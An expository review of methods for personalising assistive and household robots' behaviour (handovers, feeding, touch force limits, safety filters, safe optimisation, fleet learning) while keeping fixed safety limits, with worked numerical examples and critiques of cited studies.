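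Even after a robot learns how hard a person usually pulls to take an object, it should guard more against letting go too early than against holding on too long. Releasing a cup of tea too early can spill it, while holding on too long means the person has to pull again or ask. The robot could therefore learn to accept a weaker pull from someone with little strength, but only while its sensors show that the person is carrying most of the cup's weight.

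### Learning a whole handover from ratings and rankings

Kupcsik and colleagues let people teach a robot by judging complete handovers. A robot arm handed a large bottle of water to people who were sitting, walking or running. They could score a handover from 1 to 10 or say whether it was better than the previous one. The robot adjusted seven numbers: two distances that determined when it followed the person's hand, four values for the stiffness of its arm, and the slope k of its grip. A statistical model estimated the scores of settings the robot had not tried, so it needed fewer real handovers.

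In preliminary experiments, the robot learned to hand over the bottle naturally and to adapt to how fast the person was moving. Adapting to individual preferences and other objects remained a goal. As with the humanoid's force limit, an engineer can read the seven numbers and restrict each to a safe range. The method also limits how much each update can change the robot's settings, though many small updates could still add up to unsafe drift.

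Dennler and colleagues looked at what it is like to teach a robot in this way. Their method, CMA-ES-IG, has people rank three motions at a time. Three motions have six possible orders, so one ranking can give the robot up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two. The robot chooses what to show as follows:

1. It describes each handover by four numbers, which a neural network derived from 1,000 sample motions.
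2. It draws many candidates at random around its current best guess.
3. It sorts them into three groups of similar motions and shows the person the middle of each group.
4. The person ranks the three motions.
5. The robot moves its best guess towards the motions she ranked highly and searches more widely in the directions that seem promising.

The grouping makes the three motions look different enough to rank. The researchers compared this method with two others, Infogain and CMA-ES. Infogain chooses the motions whose ranking would give the robot the most information. These tend to be motions that score equally under its current estimate, so a person can rank for a long time without seeing the robot improve. CMA-ES works like the new method but without the grouping. Its motions improve, but they can look so alike that people struggle to rank them.

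Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 taught a real robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, using a different method for each object. They also taught a small tabletop robot to make happy, sad and angry gestures. The results below combine the two tasks. The first two rows use a scale from 0 to 8, and the last uses a scale from 0 (least preferred method) to 2 (most preferred).

| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Infogain |
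|---|---|---|---|
| Robot seemed to adapt | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Easy to use | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall preference | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People preferred the method in which they could see progress, although Infogain was slightly more accurate at matching people's preferences in a simulation with four numbers to learn. The participants were few and young, and the pooled results don't show how much of the difference came from the handovers. The study measured people's opinions of the teaching, but not how hard the robot gripped or when it let go.

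The method needs a collection of motions that complete the task, gathered beforehand. Gathering them takes a lot of work, but engineers could remove every motion that comes too close to the face before anyone starts ranking. The four numbers are hard to interpret. A carer who reads that the second one has changed from 0.3 to 0.7 cannot tell from that where the spoon will go.

### Do people notice whose preferences the robot follows?

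One of the main choices in feeding is whether the robot puts the spoon into the person's mouth or stops in front of it and lets her lean forward. In *Personalization Framework for Adaptive Robotic Feeding Assistance*, Canal, Alenyà and Torras had a caregiver make this choice by guiding the robot's arm through several feeding movements. If the movements vary on the way to the mouth but match once they reach it, the robot infers that precision matters only at the mouth.

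The caregiver could move the robot's limp arm through the whole motion or push a moving arm off its factory path. When the caregiver pushed a moving arm, the two worked against each other, which left oscillations of about half a centimetre in the learned path. A softer arm oscillated more, and a stiffer one took more effort to push. Oscillations of that size matter when a spoon is entering someone's mouth, though they would hardly matter when handing over a cup. The caregiver may also teach motions that are convenient for the caregiver rather than for the person being fed. Most of these tests used a mannequin, so nobody was being fed who could object.

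*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) later tested whether people can tell when a robot respects their preferences. Thirty able-bodied adults had robot arms feed them with an empty spoon, fit a shoe and help them into a jacket. Before each task, they chose how fast the robot should move and how often it should speak. For feeding, they also chose how close it should come, and for the other tasks they said how far they could move their foot or arm. The robot did each task twice. In two of each person's three tasks, one run followed their choices and the other went against them. In the remaining task, both runs used the same settings, which went against the person's choices.

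Participants said which run had followed their choices, or that they were unsure. They were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The rate was 80 per cent for the shoe, 70 for the jacket and 67 for feeding. According to the published percentages, when one run had followed their choices, participants identified it in 47 of 60 cases. When neither had, they still credited one of the runs in 12 of 30. Some said afterwards that they had assumed one run must have used their preferences, although the researchers had told them this might not be so.

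Most people therefore notice when a robot follows their preferences, but a sizeable minority don't notice when it ignores them. Participants were least accurate during feeding, where a mistake could do the most harm. The researchers had allowed only a narrow range of speeds near the face, so there was less to notice, and they suggest that anxiety may also have distracted people. A home robot should state its settings before it starts, because users may be mistaken when they say it is following their preferences.

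The study also found that people enjoyed the tasks more when the robot followed their preferences, but this evidence is weaker. Participants rated their agreement with a leading statement, that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences, rather than rating each run separately. Average agreement was 4.02 out of 5 when one of the two runs had used their preferences and 3.27 when neither had. For feeding alone, the difference was not statistically significant.

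Canal and colleagues did not recruit people who depend on care, because the experiment might have caused them stress or given them false hopes, and because participants had to understand its purpose. They argue that if able-bodied people rejected the robot, dependent people probably would too. But acceptance by able-bodied people does not show that dependent people would also accept it, because able-bodied people know they can turn away from a spoon coming towards their face.

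Robots have fed only a few people with disabilities at home. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports about 2,000 feedings with nine able-bodied people. The robot then spent three days at the home of Henry Evans, who has a severe motor impairment, and completed 70 feedings there without an anomaly. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding system whose developers consulted 21 people with disabilities and then tested it for five days in homes with two users. Users say or type what they want, and a language model changes the robot's behaviour tree, a structured plan of its actions, to match. They can also invent their own gestures to control the robot, which could help someone who can neither push the arm nor speak clearly.

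### People who cannot complain

Complaints are a poor guide to whether a robot is pressing too hard on someone who cannot push its arm away or cannot feel the contact. Diabetes, a stroke or a spinal injury can leave part of the body numb, and fragile skin can tear before a touch hurts. In the invented example below, there is a 20 per cent chance, before considering her response, that the robot is gripping a woman's forearm too hard. She never complains about a grip that is fine. The table shows how likely the grip is to be too hard if she says nothing.

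| Chance that she complains when the grip is too hard | After 1 silent contact | After 10 silent contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 8% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

Ten quiet contacts are good evidence about the first woman but no evidence about the third. Even the 8 per cent for the second woman is too optimistic, because it treats each silence as independent. If her illness kept her from speaking on Monday, it probably will on Tuesday too. A robot that interprets every silence as approval will become most confident about the people who object least, even when their silence tells it little about what they want.

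Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, built a system for tasks such as washing someone in bed, in which the robot's arm touches several parts of the body at once. It keeps a separate force limit for each part:

limit = 0.7 × pain threshold × acceptance

The pain thresholds come from earlier measurements of how much force people can bear. Acceptance is how often people in a survey chose that body part as suitable for a robot's helping touch, compared with the part they chose most often. If the pain threshold were 100 newtons, the limit would be 70 newtons for the most accepted part and 35 newtons for one chosen half as often. The survey had 98 participants with an average age of 58, many of them with disabilities.

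The limits can conflict, since easing the pressure on the stomach may push the robot's arm harder against the shoulder. The robot therefore learns which limits to satisfy first. If someone says "my stomach hurts a bit", it lowers the limit for the stomach and withdraws its arm. It then tries different priorities in a simulation of the person and the bed, and resumes once it finds an order that works. This keeps most of the trial and error away from the person's body. Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried it, and seven preferred it to a version that reordered its priorities by a simple rule. In a separate test, 10 of 11 young adults preferred describing their discomfort to stating a force in newtons.

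This design could fail someone who is numb on one side. If a stroke has left a woman without feeling in her left arm, she will complain only about her right side, so the robot will give that side priority and may shift pressure to the left. The system still penalises forces above the stored limit for her left arm, but that limit is based on the point at which other people feel pain and may be far too high for her. Madan and colleagues plan to work with people who have limited mobility, which would be the first real test of this.

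For people like her, someone who can examine her skin and knows her condition should set the starting limits, and the robot should never raise them just because nobody has objected. Each limit should cover how long contact lasts, since light pressure can damage skin if it lasts long enough. It should also cover rubbing, which can tear fragile skin at a force that would be harmless if applied straight down. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated springs leave out friction and the way living tissue gives, so training with them doesn't expose a robot to either.

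The robot could also record where it touched her, how hard and for how long, so that a carer can compare the record with any red marks at the next wash. If a mark appears where the recorded force was within the limit, the limit was too high, and the carer can lower it without waiting for her to complain.

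## Learning a person's safety margins within fixed limits

When a carer lowers a force limit or a person asks for more room, the new number protects her only if part of the robot enforces it. A safety filter does this by checking each command just before it reaches the motors. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that turns the robot's state x into one number. The number is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, h is the robot's distance from the person minus 0.5. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

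dh/dt ≥ −γh

dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing, and γ sets how quickly the robot may use it up. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may approach, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. A robot that starts outside the minimum distance and always obeys the condition therefore never gets closer than that distance. If the planner's command u_ref breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the allowed command u that minimizes ‖u − u_ref‖².

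Suppose γ is 1 per second and the robot is 0.8 metres from a person who is sitting still. The margin is 0.3 metres, so the robot may approach at up to 0.3 metres per second. If the planner commands 0.6 metres per second towards her and 0.2 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.3 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The table shows what happens if learning changes different parts of the system.

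| What learning changes | Minimum distance | γ | Fastest approach from 0.8 m | Closest the robot can come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the objective | 0.5 m | 1 | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 m |
| How quickly it may use up the margin | 0.5 m | 2 | 0.6 m/s | 0.5 m |
| The minimum distance | 0.3 m | 1 | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m |

If learning changes only the objective, the robot still stops half a metre away, however badly the learning goes. Learning that changes γ or the minimum distance alters the filter itself, so a mistake changes what the filter allows. γ is safer to personalise than the minimum distance because it doesn't change where the robot stops. A high γ may make the robot's approach alarming, but a separate speed limit can contain that. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025), which puts barriers around a person's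 head and hands, describes the same trade-off, in which a larger γ lets the arm work nearer the boundary and keep closer to its planned path.

The guarantee depends on the robot always being able to carry out an allowed command. If the woman leans forward at 0.4 metres per second, the margin shrinks at that speed even when the robot stands still, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second. If she falls towards it at 1 metre per second, it has to back away at 0.7 metres per second, and if there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition.

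The robot also has to update its commands often enough. With γ at 2 and one command per second, a robot 0.8 metres away would move at 0.6 metres per second for the whole second and end up 0.2 metres from her. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) proved in *CBF-RL* that the condition also holds for robots that act in steps, with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of a hundredth of a second or less short enough in typical simulations.

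### Above the filter or inside it

Some researchers prevent learning from overriding the safety rules. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) write the rules in a formal language that can express timing, such as "always stay half a metre away". Comparisons, rankings or demonstrations change the weights attached to the rules, but the robot's behaviour must still obey the rules.

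In *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a person's preferences into a task plan, code that scores the robot's motions, and parameters for its safety controller, so people don't have to give much feedback. But if one of those parameters were a minimum distance, a misunderstood remark could lower it, so a home robot would need fixed limits on what the language model can write.

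A third option is to use the filter only during training. Yang and colleagues filtered a simulated humanoid's actions while it learned and rewarded it for proposing actions that needed no filtering. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. They left the filter out because humanoids have little computing time to spare and noisy sensors. But if a robot keeps learning at home, later corrections could weaken the cautious behavior it learned in training, and nothing would check its commands.

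Engineers can accidentally change how safe a robot is while adjusting something else. In *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) sort the adjustable settings of a robot with a safety filter into those for the task, those for the safety condition and those for running the software, such as how precisely it solves the filter's equation. They warn that approximations made to save computing time can lead to unsafe behaviour. An update that speeds up the calculation therefore needs the same checks as one that changes γ.

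### A warning force that adapts to its user

The most detailed recent work on personalising a barrier function, Zhang and Tron's *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), concerns people who steer a robot themselves. In their study, an operator flew a drone with a stylus that pushes back when the drone nears an obstacle. The system calculates the command a safety filter would have chosen and pushes in proportion to the difference between that command and the operator's. The drone still carries out the operator's command, so the push is only a warning.

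The operator controls the drone's acceleration, so the condition has to include how fast the margin is already shrinking:

d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁h − k₂·dh/dt

The gains k₁ and k₂ determine when the warning begins and how strong it is. In the invented example below, a drone is 0.3 metres outside its minimum clearance and approaching at a steady 0.3 metres per second.

| k₁ | k₂ | Braking the condition requires | Warning force |
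|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 m/s² | Moderate |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 m/s² | Three times as strong |
| 4 | 4 | None yet | None yet |

The gains are all that the system learns. The minimum clearance stays fixed, and so does the formula for h. Few people could choose the gains directly, because small changes can have unintuitive effects on the force. Instead, they teach the system from a recording:

1. The operator flies the drone with the standard gains while the system records the flight and the forces.
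2. The operator watches the flight again and feels the recorded forces through the stylus.
3. At a few moments, the operator makes the force stronger or weaker. Its direction cannot be changed.
4. A statistical model fills in the wanted strength between those moments. Far from any edit, it returns to the standard strength.
5. The system adjusts the gains, within set bounds, until the forces it calculates come as close as possible to the wanted ones. It can learn separate gains for different kinds of object, such as cars and trees.

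Zhang and Tron tested the method on 358 moments from one simulated flight. Using one pair of gains for all objects reduced the mean squared error between the calculated and the wanted force from 1.88 to 1.51. Using separate gains for the two most relevant kinds of object reduced it to 1.45, which is 23 per cent below the starting value. Most of the mismatch remained, partly because the operator's edits varied from moment to moment while each kind of object had only one pair of gains. The system was also tested on the same moments it had learned from, so the results don't show how well the gains would work on another flight.

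They then flew a real drone around three obstacles. The operator asked for a stronger warning near one obstacle, a weaker one near another, and none near the third, and the learned forces followed this pattern. Because nobody can fly exactly the same path twice, Zhang and Tron present the flight as a demonstration. They plan a user study, which would provide the first evidence of how much effort the teaching takes and whether people find it easy.

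Earlier researchers have built the closest match at home, a powered wheelchair with a joystick that pushes back. A driver might want a strong warning near stairs and a weak one near the kitchen table, where she has to get close.

The teaching method is the most useful part for a robot that steers itself. A user could watch a recording of the previous day's delivery and mark where the robot should have slowed down, without a real arm moving toward her. The robot would keep its factory behaviour wherever she marked nothing.

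Switching the response off, as with the drone, would not be safe on a home robot. The drone's operator could still see the obstacle and steer around it, but a home robot's filter changes the command itself, so turning it off near the armchair would leave the woman there with no protection. The person teaching the robot may also not be the person at risk. A husband who finds the robot slow should not be able to make it brake later near his wife.

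A self-steering robot would also need stricter bounds on the gains. Zhang and Tron require them to be positive and not too large, which is enough for a warning. But if a self-steering robot with a minimum distance of 0.5 metres learned a k₁ of 4 and a k₂ of 1, started from rest 0.8 metres from a person, and braked only as hard as the condition required, it would come within about 0.37 metres of them before moving back. To prevent this, k₂² has to be at least 4k₁, and the robot must not already be approaching too fast when the filter takes over. A robot that learned its gains freely could come closer than its minimum distance even if nobody had changed that distance.

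### Margins when the robot has to touch someone

A robot that helps someone into a jacket can't keep a minimum distance from them, so *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) defines physical safety as either avoiding a collision or making sure that any impact is safe. The paper's planner guarantees this with high probability, given a model of the person's movement that allows for uncertainty.

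Tasks with constant contact, such as rehabilitation exercises, can involve several limits at once. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) builds safety measures for such contact into barrier functions and ranks strict safety tasks above a series of softer ones. A person's preferences could be among the softer tasks, so the robot would follow them only as far as the strict ones allow.

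Robots can also learn what feels safe to a person. In *Robot Behavior Adaptation in Physical Human-Robot Interactions Based on Learned Safety Preferences*, Majd and Soltani-Zarrin (2025) adapt a robot's behaviour during physical contact to these preferences. In related work, Ngo and Soltani Zarrin (2025) use information about the person, the robot and the situation to estimate how the person perceives the contact. A learned model then recommends behaviour that should improve that perception. They evaluated a reduced version of the estimator with data from a user study.

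A person's sense of safety can be wrong in either direction. A man who takes blood thinners may be at ease with a grip that bruises him, while his neighbour may be terrified of a touch that could not hurt her. Her fear is a good reason to make the robot gentler, but his ease does not justify a firmer grip. What the robot learns about how safe people feel should therefore influence only its choice among permitted movements.

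### Trying only settings that should be safe

Someone has to find good values for settings such as γ or carrying speed, and a home robot can't simply try them all. Bayesian optimisation needs few trials because it uses a statistical model to predict the results of settings it has not tried, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The safe version also predicts whether a setting would break a limit, and tries it only if

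μ + βσ ≤ limit

where μ is the prediction, σ its uncertainty and β the degree of caution. In the invented example below, a robot is learning how fast it can carry tea. The tea may slosh up the side of the cup by at most 10 millimetres, and β is 2.

| Speed | Predicted slosh | Uncertainty | Cautious estimate | Try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 4 mm | 0.5 mm | 5 mm | Yes |
| 0.35 m/s | 6 mm | 1.5 mm | 9 mm | Yes |
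| 0.45 m/s | 8 mm | 3 mm | 14 mm | Not yet |

If the robot tries 0.35 metres per second and measures 6 millimetres, its estimates for nearby speeds also become more certain. The uncertainty at 0.45 metres per second might fall to 0.9 millimetres, which would lower the cautious estimate to 9.8 millimetres and allow a trial. The robot works outwards from settings known to be safe.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can measure whatever the limit applies to. It can measure how much tea sloshes, but not how afraid a person is. The measured quantity must also vary smoothly with the settings, and engineers need to know how sharply it can change. This relationship must stay the same over time, so a new cup with a wider rim would invalidate what the robot had learned.

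Wang, Li and colleagues also assume that the limits are independent, and show that a setting chosen with cautious estimates is then safe with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^q, where δ is the accepted chance of error for each limit and q is the number of limits. With three limits and a 5 per cent chance of error for each, the guaranteed probability is about 86 per cent. A guarantee at that level may be acceptable for tuning a machine in an empty laboratory, but not for carrying hot tea over someone's lap.

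Even that figure requires a very large β. After ten trials with δ at 0.05, the formula gives a β of more than 200, even if the trials could reveal only a little about the limit. In the example, a β of 200 would rule out every speed in the table. In practice, researchers commonly set β to 2, which lets the robot learn something, but the proof no longer applies.

In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) tested a well-known safe method, SafeOpt, with β set to 2. When its statistical model was correct, SafeOpt rarely broke the limit, but it explored so little that it did no better than choosing settings at random. On test problems that did not match the model, it sometimes got stuck near its starting point and broke the limit slightly more often than their own method, which has no safety guarantee.

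A safe optimiser is therefore most useful underneath a separate filter. The optimiser can help the robot avoid spilling tea while it looks for a good speed, and the filter can enforce the speed limit even if the optimiser's model is wrong.

### Learning from crashes

CrashPBO, a method from Menn and colleagues, learns from failures instead of trying to rule them out. A person watches the robot use two different settings and says which result is better. She can also report either result as a crash, meaning anything she finds unacceptable. The program records a crashed setting as worse than every setting that has not crashed. If eight settings have worked and two have crashed, this adds 16 comparisons, which steer the search away from settings similar to the two that crashed.

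The method needs no formula for good or safe behaviour, but it assumes that at least one of the first settings is acceptable. It was tested on simulated problems in which about half of all settings crashed. Using crash reports reduced the share of trials that crashed from 30 to 11 per cent when each new setting was compared with the best one so far, and from 18 to 12 per cent when both settings in every comparison were new.

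Menn and colleagues then tried the method on real machines. Three members of their laboratory each taught a small drone to do a backflip in 15 trials, with two or three crashes each. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. In another test, one person tuned a motor that swings a pendulum upright. The swing-up failed in 4 of 20 trials with crash reports, 8 with comparisons alone and 9 with random settings. With a small weight on the pendulum, it failed 6, 8 and 12 times respectively.

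Nobody sat beside these machines. Menn and colleagues define a crash as something the system can recover from, which fits a drone falling to a laboratory floor but not a person being scalded. They also say that crash reports do not guarantee safety. At home, the method suits outcomes that are unpleasant but harmless, such as a robot startling someone as it approaches, and only within hard limits that already exclude injuries. A person could also use it with an empty cup before the robot carries a full one.

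A single crash report also has a large effect. If a slamming door startles the woman while the robot is approaching at a speed she would otherwise like, and she reports a crash, the robot ranks that speed below every setting that has not crashed, even ones she merely tolerates. In the pendulum experiment, the same starting setting failed in one run and succeeded in another. A home robot could retry a rejected setting in a harmless situation, but only after asking her. Menn and colleagues note that their users gave consistent feedback and that they have not yet studied less reliable ones.

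### Hazards that a filter misses

A filter can enforce only the limits that engineers or users have given it. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated a wheeled robot in a home with an expensive rug. A filter that used only the obstacles on the robot's map kept it off the furniture but let it drive over the rug, because a mapping system registers a rug as free floor.

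One solution is to let people add forbidden areas by speaking. When someone says "Don't drive over the rug", a vision-language model finds the rug in the camera image, and the system marks that part of the floor as forbidden. The system then uses a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to work out every position and heading from which the robot could no longer avoid the area. This calculation accounts for how tightly the robot can turn and allows for some disturbance to its motion. A safety filter takes over when the robot is about to enter one of these states.

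In two simulated rooms and a real test with caution tape, only the robot with both the spoken instruction and the filter stayed out of the forbidden areas. A robot that got the same instruction but had no filter hit something or crossed the forbidden area. The protection slowed the robot, which took 26 seconds to reach its goal in the tape test, compared with 18 for a robot that drove straight through.

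The protection also depended on how people phrased the instruction. When the instruction mentioned the "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size, so part of the real area stayed open. When it mentioned the "exercise station", the area was four times too large and covered most of the room. The update took three seconds, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 1.5 metres. If the instruction came too late, the robot was already inside the area, and the filter could only move it out as fast as possible.

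Errors in perception shift the safety boundary unnoticed. If a camera overestimates distances by 10 centimetres, a robot with a minimum distance of 50 centimetres will stop at 40 while its records show that it kept its limit. Precautions against faulty readings can also hide real obstacles. Zhang and Tron's simulated drone avoided reacting to stray measurements by using a depth value farther away than the nearest reading for an object. The same precaution could make a home robot miss an outstretched finger. Their real drone used a motion-capture system, which few homes have.

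A correct safety filter with accurate sensors can still enforce the wrong distance. Half a metre may be more than enough when a robot is carrying a folded towel, but far too little when it is carrying a pan of hot oil. A distance limit also doesn't prevent a cup from tipping over at a permitted distance, or keep the robot from standing between someone and the bathroom. Engineers can add a barrier for each hazard, but every extra barrier makes it more likely that at some moment no command will satisfy them all, so they have to decide in advance which limit to relax.

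### More cautious at once, less cautious after confirmation

Santos and colleagues' system can add forbidden areas but cannot remove them. This is an extreme version of a reasonable rule, that a robot may become more cautious as soon as someone asks, or even seems to ask, but needs clear confirmation before it becomes less cautious. The rule makes sense because a robot that wrongly moves closer could hurt someone, while one that wrongly moves back is only a nuisance. If the rule were applied to the robot's minimum distance from a person, a request for more room would take effect immediately, while a request for less would wait for confirmation and could never reduce the distance below the factory minimum.

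The rule stops one misheard remark from reducing a person's protection. But over months, it lets mistakes add up to too much caution. Suppose a robot misinterprets one remark a week as a request for five more centimetres. After 20 weeks it will stop a metre further away than anyone wanted, and the woman will no longer be able to reach her tea. A robot could prevent this by treating extra caution as temporary: it would back off at once, keep the new distance for the rest of the day and then ask whether to make it permanent.

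Changing the minimum distance immediately can also be dangerous. Suppose the robot is handing over a cup from 0.8 metres away when it raises its minimum distance from 0.5 to 1.2 metres. It is now 0.4 metres inside the forbidden zone, and with γ at 1 the filter makes it retreat at 0.4 metres per second while the woman's fingers are round the handle. The new distance should apply only after she has taken the cup or let go of it.

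In the cases below, a robot that stayed further away, moved more slowly or acted more gently would put the person at risk, so these changes do not always make it more cautious.

| Situation | What simple caution would do | Safer first response |
|---|---|---|
| She winces while the robot helps her stand | Let go and back away | Keep supporting her and lower her into the chair |
| She cries out as hot tea passes over her lap | Stop above her lap | Take the cup back the way it came, then stop |
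| She pushes the robot in a doorway | Stand still and block the way | Clear the doorway |
| She says "keep back" as it brings her medicine | Stay out of reach with the pills | Put them on a table she can reach |

Engineers have to define which response is the cautious one for each task before the robot enters a home, ideally with therapists and carers who know how people fall. When a robot supports someone's weight, a firmer hold may be the cautious choice, so loosening it would need confirmation. In some tasks, either change is risky. A robot that steadies a woman with fragile skin can bruise her by holding too tightly or drop her by holding too loosely, so it should not adjust its grip automatically beyond a narrow range that someone has checked.

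Confirmation can also fail, because people who have to approve every change soon agree without listening, and someone who depends on the robot may agree for fear it will stop helping. The robot should ask rarely and at a calm moment. It could then show her the new distance once, with nothing in its gripper, and let her undo the change with a word or a switch.

If the person can't answer for herself, a carer may have to decide for her, but the carer's convenience is not a reason to bring the robot closer. A request to hurry because the robot is in the way of the vacuum cleaner should not change how fast it moves near the person's face.

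## Household robots that keep learning after they are sold

In 2026 a few companies began to offer general-purpose robots for the home, and at least one says its robot will keep learning there. GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1, a humanoid on wheels, on 20 May. Shen and Du (2026) reported in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the first 100 had entered household testing by 7 June. Zhu Zheng, who heads the SeeLight brand, told them that the robot would "continue learning through real-world use". His statement doesn't specify who would correct the robot, or whether a correction in one flat would change only that robot or all 100.

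Shen and Du describe a demonstration in a model apartment in Wuhan, where a robot served breakfast in under eight minutes. The robots had learned their chores there in less than a month of training. Zhu said trials would open to real households, including some with children or elderly residents, in the third quarter, so it is unclear how many of the 100 robots were working in occupied homes in June.

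People who tried the robots found them slow. According to media reports cited in the same article, folding one garment often took more than ten minutes, and a robot sometimes spilled water when trying to grasp a mug. The article mentions no injuries and does not link the spills to anything the robot had learned. A wet mug or a poor grip could explain them just as well, so they are not evidence of unsafe drift.

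Tau Robotics rents out humanoid robots that vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. In August 2026, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described a pilot programme open to 1,000 households in San Francisco, at $30 an hour. Tau trains the robots with artificial intelligence. A customer who rents this way could get a different robot on each visit. Her preferences would then have to be stored under her name rather than in one machine, and a mistake in her record would carry over to each new robot.

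1X's NEO is closer to a household appliance. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) gave its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and said it was expected in American homes at the end of the year. Human operators would control it at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. In late October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра described it in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) as already on sale but run by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) points out that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

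If a company trains its robots on recordings of remote operators controlling them, the robots learn from the operators' judgment of what a good movement looks like. An operator may not know the preferences of the person in the home, such as a woman who dislikes things crossing in front of her face when she is sitting in her armchair.

### How a large model learns from corrections

Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement. The model usually produces a short sequence of future movements at a time. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model may compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs tens of commands a second. If a model computes three times a second, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second can travel 8 centimetres before the model reacts to a push. The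 arm therefore still needs a faster controller that yields to the push immediately.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has published one way of improving such a model after its first training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, taught two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Their procedure, called RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes control by remote when the robot goes wrong.
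2. A second network learns from the recordings to predict how many steps remain until the robot finishes.
3. The system uses these predictions to mark each recorded movement as good or bad.
4. The main network trains on all the recordings, with the marks as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, this input is always set to "good", so the network produces the kind of movement that earned that mark.

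The marks depend on the advantage, which is roughly the number of steps a movement saved:

A = steps expected before − steps expected afterwards − steps taken

Failed attempts carry a large penalty. In the invented example below, a robot carrying tea predicts that it will need 70 more steps, and the system marks a movement as good if its advantage is above zero.

| Movement over the next ten steps | Steps expected afterwards | Advantage | Mark |
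|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, close to her face | 50 | +10 | Good |
| Wide, around her chair | 70 | −10 | Bad |
| Wide, with an operator steering | 70 | −10 | Good |

A home robot can bring a woman her tea by two paths, and it learns to prefer the one close to her face because it is faster. To prevent this, someone would have to label such deliveries as failures or steer the robot around her.

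Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as good, whatever its advantage, so the operator's wide path counts as good. They consider this reasonable if experts always correct well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the same rule for humanoids in shops. If a manufacturer extended the rule to everyone in a household, a grandchild's tug on the arm would be treated as an expert's correction.

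With RECAP, practice on the real robots more than doubled the number of espressos and mixed laundry items they completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. But the researchers measured only success and speed, so the results do not show that the robots suited anyone's personal preferences better.

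One of their experiments comes closer to learning a preference. They counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with nobody correcting its movements, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A household could in principle use this method to teach its own way of folding, but at ten shirts a day, 1,200 attempts would take four months. The experiment also used a single shirt that always started in the same position.

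Corrections mainly helped with large mistakes. Amin and colleagues note that taking control of the robot disrupts its work, and that even experts cannot correct it consistently or improve subtle aspects of its behaviour, such as overall speed. It may be just as hard to use corrections to teach a robot how close to someone's face it can move a cup.

Each round of training starts from the original pre-trained network, which the researchers found helps avoid drift. But the recordings accumulate, so a bad correction marked as good is reused in every later round. A round can also make the robot worse. When the robots assembled boxes, their output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a company that released every new version automatically would have sent its customers the slower one.

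### What a fleet learns together

Robots can pool their experience. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots practised eight tasks, such as brewing tea and restocking groceries. Their attempts and any human interventions trained one shared network, and every robot regularly received the improved version. The average success rate reached 95 per cent, typically after a few hours of practice.

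In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), after an initial period of expert supervision, up to 96 robots improved a shared network without new corrections. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments. People only labelled the attempts and reset the workspace. On robots that had supplied no training data, the success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

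In both systems, the network receives people's judgement of the result only as success or failure. Wang and colleagues list preferences among the things robots will encounter in homes, but their reward is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. A robot that delivers the tea but frightens the woman on the way would still get a 1.

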